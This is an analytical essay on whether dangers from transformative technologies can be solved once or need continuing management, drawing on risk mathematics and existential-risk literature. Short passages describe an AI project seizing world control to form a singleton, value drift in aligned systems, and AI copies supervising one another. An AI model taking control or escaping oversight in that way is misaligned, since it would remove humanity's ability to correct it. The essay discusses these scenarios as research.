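# Governing transformative technologies over a century: one-time solutions and continuing management

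## What is the difference between solving a technological danger and managing it?

A transformative technology, such as steam power or nuclear weapons, changes how a whole society lives, produces or fights, and its dangers are on a similar scale. People hold two broad views of what a society can do about these dangers. One is that a single achievement can end a danger, such as a treaty, a technical fix, or a world authority strong enough to enforce a ban. The other is that the danger lasts as long as the technology, or the knowledge behind it, so people have to keep working to control it. A state that has ended a danger can send its inspectors home and spend the money elsewhere, but if the danger was only under control, withdrawing the inspectors lets it return.

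Both views concern governance, which has a narrow and a broad sense. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama uses the narrow one, "a government's ability to make and enforce rules, and to deliver services". Düvel and Schmidt (2026), in *The obligation to long-term governance*, adopt it because they want to know what the state owes to people who cannot yet vote. Sardo, Kuppler and Scheer (2025), in *Navigating the future*, use the broad sense, which covers all interactions among governments, public bodies, companies and civil society aimed at solving a common problem. The broad sense suits technology better because the firms that build a dangerous machine usually know more about it than the government does and are responsible for much of the work of keeping it safe.

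### Three tests for a closed problem

A closed problem is a danger that stays away without further work. Continuing management keeps a danger low only as long as the work continues. A hundred years without an accident could come from either, so a good safety record is not enough to tell them apart.

A technological danger is solved, rather than managed, if it meets three conditions. It must be gone, not just rare. It must not be able to return through neglect. And bringing it back must take an effort so large and visible that others would notice in time to object.

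An imaginary town reaches its market by an old bridge over a wide river. Ice forms on the deck in winter, and every few years a car slides through the railing. The town digs a tunnel under the river, pulls the bridge down and sells the steel. This solves the problem, because neglect cannot bring the danger back. Even if the council stopped meeting for thirty years, the bridge would still be gone. Someone who wanted a new one would have to raise the money, order the steel and spend two summers building it in full view of both banks.

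Suppose instead that the town leaves the bridge standing and puts a locked gate across the road. The deaths also stop, but gates rust and a driver with a bolt cutter can get through in five minutes, so somebody has to keep looking after the gate.

A second invented town lies below sea level behind an earth dyke. Each autumn a crew fills the cracks and burrows that have formed over the summer. The town may go a century without a flood, but the danger remains because the water is higher than its fields at every high tide. If the crew stopped work for a few autumns, the sea would get in without anyone planning or building anything. The dyke therefore fails all the tests. It may still be cheap, reliable and the best thing the town ever bought, but the town will always have to pay for the crew.

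Some cases are less clear-cut. Suppose a workshop invents a device for poisoning wells, then changes its mind and destroys the only one. The danger is gone for the moment, and the device will not reappear through neglect. But the drawings survive, and three people could secretly build another in a garage within a month. The problem fails only the last test, but someone must still monitor either the drawings or the places where the device could be built. Dangers that depend on knowledge tend to be like this, because destroying an object is much easier than destroying the knowledge of how to make it.

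The test of neglect also has to specify a length of time, because a problem can count as solved over one period but not over a longer one. An earthen dyke may last three years without care and a granite one eighty, and almost anything people build needs attention again eventually.

Management need not be steady either. Düvel and Schmidt point out that a society could let its roads and bridges decay and then repair them all in one expensive burst. Regular upkeep would be cheaper and safer, but this would also work, because the decay is slow and the damage reversible. The town behind the dyke cannot wait in the same way, since the first clear sign of neglect might be the flood. Nor can a society that faces an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects), because nobody would be able to repair the damage afterwards.

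### Wicked problems and the missing stopping rule

Whether a danger counts as solved can depend on how people describe it. Replacing a bridge with a tunnel ends the danger of sliding off the bridge. The broader danger of dying while crossing the river still needs continuing management, because tunnels can flood or fill with smoke, and their pumps and fans need upkeep.

Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, distinguish "wicked" problems from "tame" ones such as puzzles, equations and chess problems. A tame problem has a stopping rule, so whoever finds the checkmate in a chess problem knows that the work is over. A wicked problem has no stopping rule, no final statement of what the problem is, and no test that settles whether an answer worked. Its answers are better or worse rather than true or false. People stop working on it because they run out of money,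 time or patience.

Rittel and Webber gave a political reason. They argued that people in a society with many outlooks share no undisputed idea of the public good and no objective definition of fairness, so nobody can show a social policy to be correct. They concluded that such problems have no solutions "in the sense of definitive and objective answers". If this conclusion applied to every technological danger, we could rule out a permanent solution to any of them without examining individual cases.

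That is too strong as a general claim, because a danger that people can state as a definite event has a stopping rule even when the policies around it have none. The citizens of the bridge town may argue for generations, with no stopping rule, over who should have paid for the tunnel and whether the village upstream deserved one too. But people on every side of the argument can walk down to the bank and see whether a car can still slide off the bridge.

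The argument also fails to distinguish between two reasons a task may never end, disagreement about goals and physical decay. The dyke is a fairly tame problem because everybody wants the sea kept out, the engineers know how to do it, and the next storm will test their work. The work still never ends, because the dyke decays. The town needs a crew and a budget to maintain it, and more debate about values would not help.

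Rittel and Webber's point still partly holds. Someone has to choose how to describe the danger, and people who want to stop paying have a motive to describe it narrowly. A council that announces the end of bridge deaths is telling the truth, but it may also want to avoid questions about the fans.

### State risk and transition risk

The tests sort dangers by what it takes to keep them away. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also sorts them by how the risk behaves over time, in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), his book on machines that far exceed human intelligence. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition and lasts as long as that condition does. A step risk comes from moving from one condition to another, and a society runs it once. Step risk is more commonly called transition risk, which describes it better.

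State risk grows with time. *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, gives the example that, unless somebody deflects it, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Transition risk begins when the transition does and generally doesn't grow with time in this way, so a slow transition is not more dangerous than a quick one just because it is slow. Other things equal, people should reduce a state risk as early as they can, because every year of delay adds to the total risk. For a transition risk, the entry draws no general presumption for or against waiting, because the better choice depends on the particular transition and on what people would do with the extra time.

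Reducing a transition risk can mean longer exposure to state risks. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) works through this trade-off for the transition discussed in *Superintelligence*. Delaying the first superintelligent machine would lower the transition risk by giving researchers longer to work out how to make its aims match those of its makers. In the meantime, the world would remain exposed to natural and man-made state risks, and other dangerous technologies might arrive first. Whether to wait therefore depends on the relative sizes of these risks. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on the chapter, Bostrom judges the state risks of the world before such machines to be low compared with the transition risk, and this is a large part of why he thinks fast progress in computer hardware is undesirable.

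Economists have since modelled the same trade-off and reached a view more favourable to speed. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that faster technological development across the board may raise the risk per year for a while and still lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. A faster society spends less time at each dangerous level of technology, so it accumulates less state risk, and a richer society will give up more for safety. They allow for exceptions, chiefly very bad policy and cases in which the acceleration is itself a source of danger. Bostrom's worry falls under the last exception. Much of the disagreement is about how much of the danger comes from staying at a given level of technology and how much comes from advancing to the next.

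One technology can carry both risks. Suppose digging the tunnel brings a 2 per cent chance of a collapse that buries the crew. This is a transition risk, and it ends when the tunnel opens. Each year after that brings a 1 in 1,000 chance of a deadly fire. The fire risk adds up to about 2 per cent over twenty years, which equals the risk from digging, and to nearly 10 per cent over a century (adding the yearly chances is close enough while they are small). Over a century, most of the danger therefore comes from fire, and an engineer who considered only the digging would miss it.

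*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* supposes that the total risk would probably stop rising soon after the first superintelligent machine appears, because either the catastrophe has already happened or the machine can prevent all later ones. The second possibility assumes that the machine both could and would prevent them. If that assumption is wrong, the machine's arrival would begin a new period with its own yearly risk.

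A transition is safely over only when nobody needs to make it again, so the risk can continue when many parties make the same transition separately. A town that digs one tunnel risks a collapse once. If a province's towns dig a new tunnel every year, the province runs that risk every year. For the province this is a state risk, even if each crew faces it only once.

The EA Forum entry links state risks with nature and transition risks with human activity. Since human activity accounts for far more of the total existential risk, it infers that most of the risk lies in moving to new conditions and little in remaining in current ones. This inference is shaky, because the entry itself claims only that some man-made risks are plausibly transition risks, and *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* counts man-made state risks alongside natural ones. A weapon kept ready to fire, for example,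 is man-made and remains dangerous every year it is kept that way. If much of the man-made risk is of this kind, a society cannot escape it merely by surviving the technology's invention. It has to either leave the dangerous condition, which might end the problem, or reduce the annual risk and keep it low.

### Long-term governance, and why a century

Sardo and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology define long-term governance as "political handling and policy-making that adequately addresses enduring problems" over an extended time, with a rule-of-thumb minimum of one generation, or about 25 years. The definition comes from a framework they published with other researchers, which also names four elements of good practice: reflexivity, anticipation, adaptation and deliberation. Because the definition includes the word "adequately", a ministry that mishandled a danger for fifty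 years would not have practised long-term governance. The term therefore describes an aim more than a type of institution.

Düvel and Schmidt define long-term problems differently, as very undesirable outcomes that people can foresee today and could still avoid, and that will appear only or mainly after about 20 years or more. They exclude existing chronic problems such as poverty and crime. The dyke is a doubtful case under their definition, because the sea could break through this winter. It clearly fits the Karlsruhe group's definition, which depends on how long a problem lasts, not how late the harm comes. The Karlsruhe definition is more useful for technologies that are dangerous from the day they go into use.

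Neither definition distinguishes closed problems from managed ones, nor is either meant to. Düvel and Schmidt treat the need for continuous effort as a feature of some long-term problems but not others. Their examples include projects that turn industrial or farm land back into natural habitat, which may take decades of effort to succeed. Such work can last a very long time and still end, whereas the town behind the dyke will always need its crew, however well the crew does its job.

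Long tasks pass from one group of people to the next. Düvel and Schmidt note that the goals of such tasks outlast electoral cycles and even a generation of civil servants, and that successors have to join in because they can easily undo earlier work. Over a century, which is four generations by the Karlsruhe group's count, these handovers are unavoidable. An inspector who works from 25 to 65 covers less than half of that time, and the people who finish the century will never have met those who began it. Few laws survive a century without amendment or repeal. An arrangement that depends on one leader's conviction, or on the memory of one bad accident, will need other support to last that long.

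A century is also short enough to study. Parliaments, courts, companies and inspectorates have left papers from a hundred years ago, so a historian can check who did the work, when it lapsed and what followed. The period is chosen for convenience, and some hazards last much longer. Spent nuclear fuel, as Düvel and Schmidt observe, needs safe storage for tens of thousands of years, and no institution has left records covering anything close to that long.

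## How low must the yearly risk be to survive a century, or indefinitely?

The hazard rate is the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given year, if it has not happened before. The chance of lasting several years is a product: the chance of getting through the first year, times the chance of getting through the next, and so on. When the yearly chances are small, this product comes very close to

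S(t) = exp(−H(t))

where S(t) is the chance of surviving to year t, and H(t) is the cumulative risk, the hazard rates of all the years so far added together. If the hazard changes continuously, H(t) is the area under its curve and the formula is exact.

Cumulative risk is the hazard added up over time, so unlike a probability it can go above 1. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) gives the example of a 1 per cent monthly hazard, which adds up to 0.12 over a year and means an 11 per cent chance of catastrophe. The gap between cumulative risk and probability widens as the total grows, and a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative risk of about 1.39.

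### A constant yearly risk

If the hazard stays the same every year, the cumulative risk is just the hazard times the number of years.

| Hazard per year | Survival after 100 years | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | under 0.01% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The yearly risk people can accept depends on what chance of survival they want and over how long. For a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century, the risk must be about 0.1 per cent a year. For the same chance over ten centuries, it must be about 0.01 per cent a year. At 1 per cent a year, a catastrophe is more likely than not within 70 years.

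Hazards from separate sources also add up. A society that faces ten dangers and wants a 90 per cent chance of surviving the century must keep each to about 0.01 per cent a year. Gan discusses a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to cap the existential risk that each leading AI company may run, for example at 1 per cent a month. Four companies at that cap would together create a cumulative hazard of 0.48 over a year, which means a 38 per cent chance of catastrophe. The group has in mind a short period of very fast development, about a year and a half at full speed. Over a century, even one company at the cap would leave a survival chance of about 6 in a million.

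No society can survive indefinitely under a constant yearly risk above zero. At 0.001 per cent a year, the chance of survival drops below one half after about 69,000 years and keeps falling towards zero. Continuing management that holds the risk at a constant low level can give a society a good chance of surviving a century. To survive indefinitely, the society would have to keep lowering the risk or find a one-time solution that eliminates it.

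### A falling yearly risk

If a danger starts at 1 per cent a year and halves every 20 years, the first 20 years add about 0.14 to the cumulative risk, the next 20 add half as much, and so on. The total never passes 0.29, so the chance of surviving forever is 75 per cent. Nearly all the danger comes in the first century, which a society has a 76 per cent chance of surviving.

Suppose instead that the hazard starts at the same 1 per cent but falls as 0.01/(1 + t/20), where t is the number of years elapsed. It also halves in the first 20 years, but the next halving takes 40 years and the one after that takes 80. Each stage has half the hazard of the stage before and lasts twice as long, so each adds the same 0.14 to the cumulative hazard and carries a 13 per cent chance of catastrophe if none has happened before it. The chance of survival is 70 per cent after a century and 29 per cent after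 10,000 years. By then the hazard is down to about 1 in 50,000 a year, but it falls too slowly to keep the chance of survival from tending to zero.

The two societies have similar chances of surviving a hundred years, 76 and 70 per cent, so somebody planning for a century can almost ignore the exact shape of the decline. Over unlimited time, the shape determines whether a society has any chance of surviving. The total hazard is infinite if the yearly hazard falls in proportion to 1/t or more slowly, but finite if it falls by a fixed percentage each year.

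Surviving indefinitely here means avoiding man-made catastrophe, because natural hazards also limit how long humanity can survive. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the natural hazard to humanity is below 1 in 870,000 a year. At that upper bound, the natural risk over a century would be about 1 in 8,700.

### Wealth and the time of perils

The time of perils is the hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives a limited period. The idea goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan. It is appealing because yearly risks compound, so anyone who thinks the risk is high today and still hopes for a long future has to believe that it will fall.

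Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with a world in which the hazard depends only on the level of technology, and technology keeps advancing. Survival is possible only if the cumulative risk is finite, so advanced technology must eventually bring the hazard towards zero fast enough. If the hazard does fall fast enough, faster progress lowers the cumulative risk by shortening the time spent at each level. If it does not, catastrophe usually happens eventually, however fast technology advances, though a permanent speed-up can sometimes make an infinite cumulative risk finite. Permanent stagnation also ends in catastrophe in this model, because society stays at one level of technology with a constant hazard. They imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if the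 century were repeated enough times, a catastrophe would presumably happen.

As Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge, this gives no reason to expect the hazard to fall. Their 2024 draft therefore adds a planner who trades consumption against safety. The hazard in any year is

hazard = d × A^α × x^β

where A is the level of technology, which also sets the most that the society could consume, x is the fraction of this maximum that it does consume, and d is a constant. A planner who sets x below 1 gives something up for safety, for example by paying for pandemic detection or banning a risky way of producing goods. The exponent α measures how strongly technology raises the hazard, and β how strongly sacrifice lowers it.

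While the society is poor, extra consumption is worth more than the safety gained by giving it up, so the planner sacrifices nothing and the hazard rises. As the society grows richer, extra consumption matters less and people have a more valuable future to lose, so after a certain date the planner gives up a growing share of consumption and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the environmental Kuznets curve, in which pollution rises and then falls as a country gets richer.

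In their simulation the hazard is 0.1 per cent a year today and peaks in about 25 years, and the chance of surviving from today onward is about 65 per cent. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, since they chose some of the values to make the graph clear. With their values, the formula implies that the hazard eventually falls by 0.4 per cent a year, halving about every 170 years, and that roughly nine-tenths of the remaining risk comes after the peak. A time of perils like this would last for centuries, and a society that relaxed once the hazard began to fall would still have most of the danger ahead of it. Speed makes little difference here either, since a sudden leap of ten years in technology would raise the chance of survival by only about 0.7 percentage points.

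The result depends on β being greater than α, which means that a society can lower the hazard by freezing its consumption and putting every further gain into safety. If that fails, only a collapse in consumption would lower it, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard as another way of destroying civilisation. In an earlier solo draft, Aschenbrenner warned that catastrophe may be unavoidable if the risk grows strongly with the scale of the economy and the returns to research diminish rapidly.

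Whether survival is possible also depends on how quickly people lose interest in extra consumption, which is measured by a third exponent, γ. If γ is above 1, people's satisfaction approaches a ceiling as they get richer, and the hazard eventually falls by a fixed percentage a year, so survival is possible. If γ is exactly 1, satisfaction has no ceiling and the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow for survival. If γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level above zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation uses a γ of 1.5, which they describe as a central estimate from macroeconomics. Such estimates come from people living now or in the recent past, but survival in the model requires γ to stay above 1 for people far richer than anyone has ever been.

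Finally, the planner must balance consumption and safety correctly by her own standards, even if she cares little about the distant future, and respond when technology changes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, regardless of how fast the dangerous technology advances. Speeding up the technology can then reduce a positive chance of survival to zero. They also cite Shulman and Thornley, who argue that real policy on existential risk is far from optimal even for governments that discount the future in the usual way.

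In the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner criticise earlier work for treating stagnation as perfectly safe. If any risky technology already exists, they argue, the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. *Strategy* (2026), from the business newsletter 2PM, quotes their main qualification. If doubling the rate of dangerous experiments more than doubles the hazard, faster growth raises transition risk, and the safest growth rate may be finite, though still above zero if there is any state risk. 2PM concludes that caution should go into directing development rather than slowing it. This goes further than the paper's 2024 draft, in which much of the benefit of growth comes from bringing severe regulation sooner.

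### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that there is good reason to expect a short time of perils. In *High risk, low reward* (*Philosophy and Public Affairs*), he finds that the value of reducing existential risk depends heavily on what happens to the risk afterwards.

He first assumes a constant risk per century, r. If each century of human life has value v, the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r. This equals the value of four centuries at a risk of 20 per cent, and of nearly a thousand at 0.1 per cent. An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f × v, however high the risk is. Halving a 20 per cent risk is more likely to prevent a catastrophe than halving a 2 per cent risk, but the expected future it protects is correspondingly shorter.

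Lasting improvements are also worth less than one might expect. If the risk is 20 per cent a century, an action that cuts it by a tenth in every future century is worth five-ninths as much as one century. Cutting it by nine-tenths in every future century is worth as much as 45 centuries. Only an action that removed the risk completely and permanently would have unlimited value, and Thorstad knows of no proposal that could do this.

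He then adds a time of perils, with N centuries at the high risk r followed by a lower risk for ever. The value of cutting this century's risk by a fraction f becomes

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × V

where V is the value of a future at the lower risk. Everything before the plus sign comes to less than the value of one century. If the action is to be worth much more than that, the value must come from the chance that it lets humanity reach the safe period. The table gives Thorstad's results for a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk, when that risk is 20 per cent. The values are in centuries of human life.

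| Later risk per century | 2 perilous centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16.0 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160.0 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

The text of Thorstad's penultimate draft gives 160 centuries for two perilous centuries followed by a risk of 0.1 per cent, but the draft's table and formula give 16 for that case and 160 for a later risk of 0.01 per cent.

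The value of reducing risk now is high only if the perilous period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20 per cent chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. It makes sense for the first to spend heavily on staying alive. The second is so unlikely to survive that the money is better spent on enjoying the time left.

The table's bottom row, a total risk of 0.01 per cent a century, is very demanding. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimates Thorstad uses, puts natural risk alone at about the same level, 1 in 10,000, for the next century. That would leave almost no room for man-made dangers unless people also reduced the natural ones. But the table is also based on a later risk that stays constant for ever, which rules out indefinite survival. Anyone who expects the risk to keep falling, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner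 do, will get larger values.

Thorstad then asks what could cause such a drop. Sagan hoped that humanity's wisdom would catch up with its power, and Ord describes humanity as an immature agent that may acquire virtues such as patience and unity as it matures. Thorstad objects that neither explains why this would happen soon or reduce the risk enough. If all countries acted as one, a country with 5 per cent of the world's people would join a body with twenty times as many people to protect and so, by his reckoning, at most twenty times the reason to act. Reducing the risk from 20 per cent to 0.1 per cent requires a two-hundredfold fall. The comparison is rough, because twenty times the motive could produce a larger or smaller fall in risk, but it puts the burden of proof on those who expect wisdom to be enough. Patience may also be limited by voters, who might reject a government much more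 patient than they are.

Settling other planets would protect people against asteroids and supervolcanoes. But most of the one-in-six risk that Ord estimates for this century is man-made, and an engineered disease could travel to Mars with the settlers. An independent settlement may also be far off. Turyshev (2026), in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, considers settlements supported from Earth a credible goal, but concludes that nobody can yet say when a population could continue without that support. One reason is that researchers do not know how low gravity and radiation would affect pregnancy and child development.

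Thorstad considers the argument from wealth one of the best for the hypothesis, but he objects to the model in Aschenbrenner's early draft, where consumption drove the risk. People who think existential risk is high mostly fear engineered pandemics and AI systems with harmful goals, and these depend more on technology than on consumption. A rich society also can't always buy safety. No number of extra workers could deflect a large asteroid with present equipment, and research into deflection could increase the danger, because the same technique could push an asteroid towards the Earth. Safety is also a global public good, so a country that pays for it gets only a fraction of the benefit and would prefer that others pay.

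Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote to the 2024 draft that they believe their current model withstands this criticism. They answer it well on what drives the risk, since the hazard in the new model rises with technology itself unless people give up a growing share of what they could consume. Their answer is weaker on whether money can buy enough safety, because the condition on α and β assumes that it can. The public-good problem also remains, since the model has one planner and the world has nearly two hundred governments. Thorstad has not shown that the risk will stay high, nor does he claim to, but the hope that it will fall quickly depends on conditions that nobody has yet shown to hold.

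### What a clean record proves

A long period without a catastrophe can occur even when the yearly hazard is high enough to make one likely within a century. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, 81 years ago. If the hazard has been constant at h a year, the chance of 81 years without use is exp(−81h), which falls to 5 per cent when h is about 3.7 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, the record is therefore compatible with any hazard up to about 3.7 per cent a year. At that level, the chance of avoiding nuclear use for the next hundred years would be about 1 in 40.

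This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean years, so it would take about 300 clean years to bring it down to 1 per cent a year, and about 3,000 to bring it down to 0.1 per cent.

The limit is an upper bound, so the true hazard may be far lower. But the record provides little evidence for distinguishing moderate hazards from low ones. A clean run of 81 years has a 44 per cent chance of happening if the hazard is 1 per cent a year and a 92 per cent chance if it is 0.1 per cent. Someone who thought these two hazards equally likely in 1945 should now favour the lower one by about two to one. This is weak evidence, yet the chance of surviving the next century is 37 per cent at the higher hazard and 90 per cent at the lower. The record provides almost no evidence for distinguishing a hazard of 0.1 per cent from one of 0.01 per cent.

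If the risk has varied, the limit applies to its average over the period. A few weeks of crisis could have carried more risk than several quiet decades. A change in the weapons, or in who controls them, could make the next 81 years more dangerous than the last 81.

Existential catastrophes raise a further problem, because only survivors can look back. Imagine a thousand planets whose inhabitants have built a weapon with a 3.7 per cent chance each year of killing them all. After 81 years, about 50 of these planets still have inhabitants. On another thousand planets, where the yearly chance is 0.1 per cent, about 920 do. Historians on all the surviving planets, in both groups, find no such catastrophe in their planet's past.

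Philosophers disagree about what these historians should conclude. On one view, any historians alive to look were bound to find a clean record, so it is no evidence about the hazard. On another, a historian who doesn't know which kind of planet she lives on should think the lower hazard more likely, since most survivors live on planets that have it. Even on the second view, the record is no stronger as evidence than it would be for an ordinary accident, so 81 clean years still cannot bring the upper limit on the yearly risk below 3.7 per cent.

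The problem is smaller for disasters that leave witnesses. Boiler explosions and aircraft crashes leave people to record them, as would a war that destroyed several cities. The estimate of natural risk that Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite also draws on how long other mammal species typically last, and people can survive to record those extinctions. There is no such comparison for technological civilisations, because humanity knows of only one.

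## Could one success close the matter for good?

Eliminating one danger leaves a society with all its others, and with any that new inventions create. Several writers have asked whether a single achievement could deal with every existential danger, including those nobody has thought of yet. Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), calls the goal existential security, a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. People who accept the time of perils hypothesis expect humanity to reach this condition if it survives long enough. But the term only describes the goal, and people would still need something to keep the risk low after reaching it.

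Three candidates for a permanent solution are a world authority with the power to stop any catastrophe, the end of invention, and institutions whose purposes are kept from changing by advanced AI. The more detailed proposals combine them.

### A single world authority

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) uses "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the main features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A singleton could be a world government, a dictatorship, a democratic republic or a superintelligent machine. It could also be a moral code that spread everywhere because its followers favoured one another and put outsiders at a disadvantage. A government that ruled the whole Earth would not qualify if independent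 space colonies lay within reach.

A singleton can solve coordination problems that rival powers may be unable to solve. Two states may both prefer that neither builds a certain weapon, yet both build it because each fears the other will and no higher authority can enforce a promise. A singleton could ban the weapon and check that both states obeyed. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes how a singleton might form quickly if one project gained a large enough lead in AI to take control of the world and stop anyone else from catching up. In that case, much would depend on one event, the success or failure of the first such project.

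The argument that a singleton will bring permanent safety assumes that one will form, try to prevent catastrophes, be able to recognise and stop all of them, and never lose its power or its purpose. Bostrom argues mainly for the first assumption. Human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms, city states, nation states and now international bodies, and he thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form. He claims only that a singleton might be perpetually stable, if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent challenges from within. He also allows that it could be good, bad or neutral.

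The definition doesn't imply the ability to stop every catastrophe. An agency that can always protect itself may be unable to protect its people, especially if it is a machine that needs neither food nor air. A perfectly united world would have no conflict, but it could still run an experiment whose danger no scientist had foreseen.

A singleton, a single authority over the whole world, would not close the problem either. The knowledge of how to build the weapon would survive, so the authority would have to keep preventing anyone from building it, though perhaps so well that everyone else could forget about the danger.

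### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the best-known argument that civilisation may need such an authority. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, which he attributes more to luck than to care. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent what they know.

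His main example is an easier kind of nuclear weapon. Real ones need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, so only states have built them. If physics had allowed anyone to release the same energy with some glass, some metal and a battery, a few people among billions would want to use such a weapon, and a treaty between governments would not stop them.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states have a limited capacity to prevent crime, the world has a limited capacity to govern itself as a whole, and people have a wide range of motives, including, in a few cases, a wish to destroy. Devastation here means a loss at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the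 world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. This is a lower threshold than existential catastrophe, and survivors might rebuild.

Bostrom considers four ways to make such a world stable: restricting technology, changing people's motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. He has limited hopes for the first two. Policing would have to stop a lone bomber, and global governance would have to stop states from attacking each other or jointly ruining something they share. To show how far policing might have to go, he imagines everyone wearing a neck tag with cameras and microphones. Software analyzes the recordings live and alerts human officers when somebody seems to be building a weapon. He offers this as an illustration of what might be enough in the worst case, and he accepts that such a system could serve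 a tyranny.

Nobody knows whether the urn contains a black ball, and past draws provide little reassurance. If there have been a thousand important inventions and none was a black ball, the chance per invention could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, by the same rule that applies to clean years. At that rate, the next thousand would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. The true rate may be zero, and later inventions may strengthen defences. The hypothesis is therefore a better reason to find out which technologies are dangerous than to put cameras on everyone now.

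### Nothing left to invent

If new dangers come from new inventions, they might stop when people run out of things to invent. Technological maturity is the hypothetical point when a society has discovered essentially everything it could discover. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, treats maturity as one of several developments that could make society far more stable than it has ever been. No new weapon would then upset the balance of power. Good forecasting would prevent many of the mistakes that have made rulers lose control, and a rich society could manage most floods, droughts and diseases. Some of this stability would come before maturity, since invention should slow as less remains to discover.

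Technological maturity would bring permanent safety only if the list of important inventions ends, humanity survives all of them, and a society that possesses all of them is safe. The third condition is the most doubtful, because a mature society has every dangerous invention within reach. Maturity ends the transition risks of invention but leaves the state risk of living with these technologies, and no society can survive a constant state risk indefinitely.

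Safety at maturity therefore depends on whether defence is easier than attack. MacAskill points out that castles and trenches once gave defenders the advantage, but only until somebody invented a way past them. At maturity there would be no more such inventions, so a defensive advantage could last indefinitely. He suggests that the distance between star systems might provide one, in which case whoever settled a system first could keep it. But an advantage for attackers would last just as long, and a society facing one would need a permanent police force.

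It would also be hard to know when technology had reached maturity. Two hundred years without an important invention could mean that nothing was left to find, or that researchers had been looking in the wrong places. Completing the list of possible inventions is a tame problem, but it has no visible stopping rule, and a society that ended inspections too early might discover its mistake when someone invented another dangerous technology.

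### Institutions that AI keeps unchanged

Laws and constitutions have always depended on people, who die, change their minds and misread their predecessors. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that AI could remove this dependence. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They define lock-in as happening when the range of possible outcomes for some important feature of the future becomes much narrower. Examples are human extinction and the founding of an institution that nothing will dislodge. They mainly discuss what would be feasible, and say much less about how likely anyone is to do it.

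The mechanism begins with storing the institution's values. Writing preserves little of what a person thought, so readers of the Bible cannot ask its writers about a technology they never saw. An AI system that had spent a long time discussing a constitution with its founders could answer such questions, and so could a digital copy of a founder's brain, if anyone learns to make one. Engineers could keep many copies of either in different places, compare them regularly and correct any that differed from the majority. Suppose each copy has a 1 per cent chance of an error at a given position between checks. The majority is then wrong at that position about once in 3,400 checks with three copies, and about once in 100,000 with five. Each added pair of copies cuts the error rate by a similar factor, provided the errors are independent. They are not independent if one meteorite can destroy several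 copies in the same building, so the copies have to be far apart.

The builders must then give the AI systems the stored values as their actual goals. Researchers call this the alignment problem, and nobody has solved it. Finnveden and colleagues think a lasting institution needs to solve only an easier version. Human-level systems would be enough, they would not have to compete with unaligned systems if the institution could ban those, and the builders could use slow and expensive methods of checking. The founders might also tolerate small differences from their own values, since their alternative would be to hand over control to a long line of descendants.

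Even an aligned system might drift, because it has to learn about the world and learning can change what it aims at. Error correction can't prevent this, because the computer is working correctly. The remedy is to start fresh copies of the original system for each difficult decision. The institution could describe the case to several copies, with the arguments in a different order for each, and compare their verdicts. It could also reset its working systems often and have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones. An institution that still feared drift could avoid the questions that caused it or, in the extreme case, stop philosophy and technological progress altogether.

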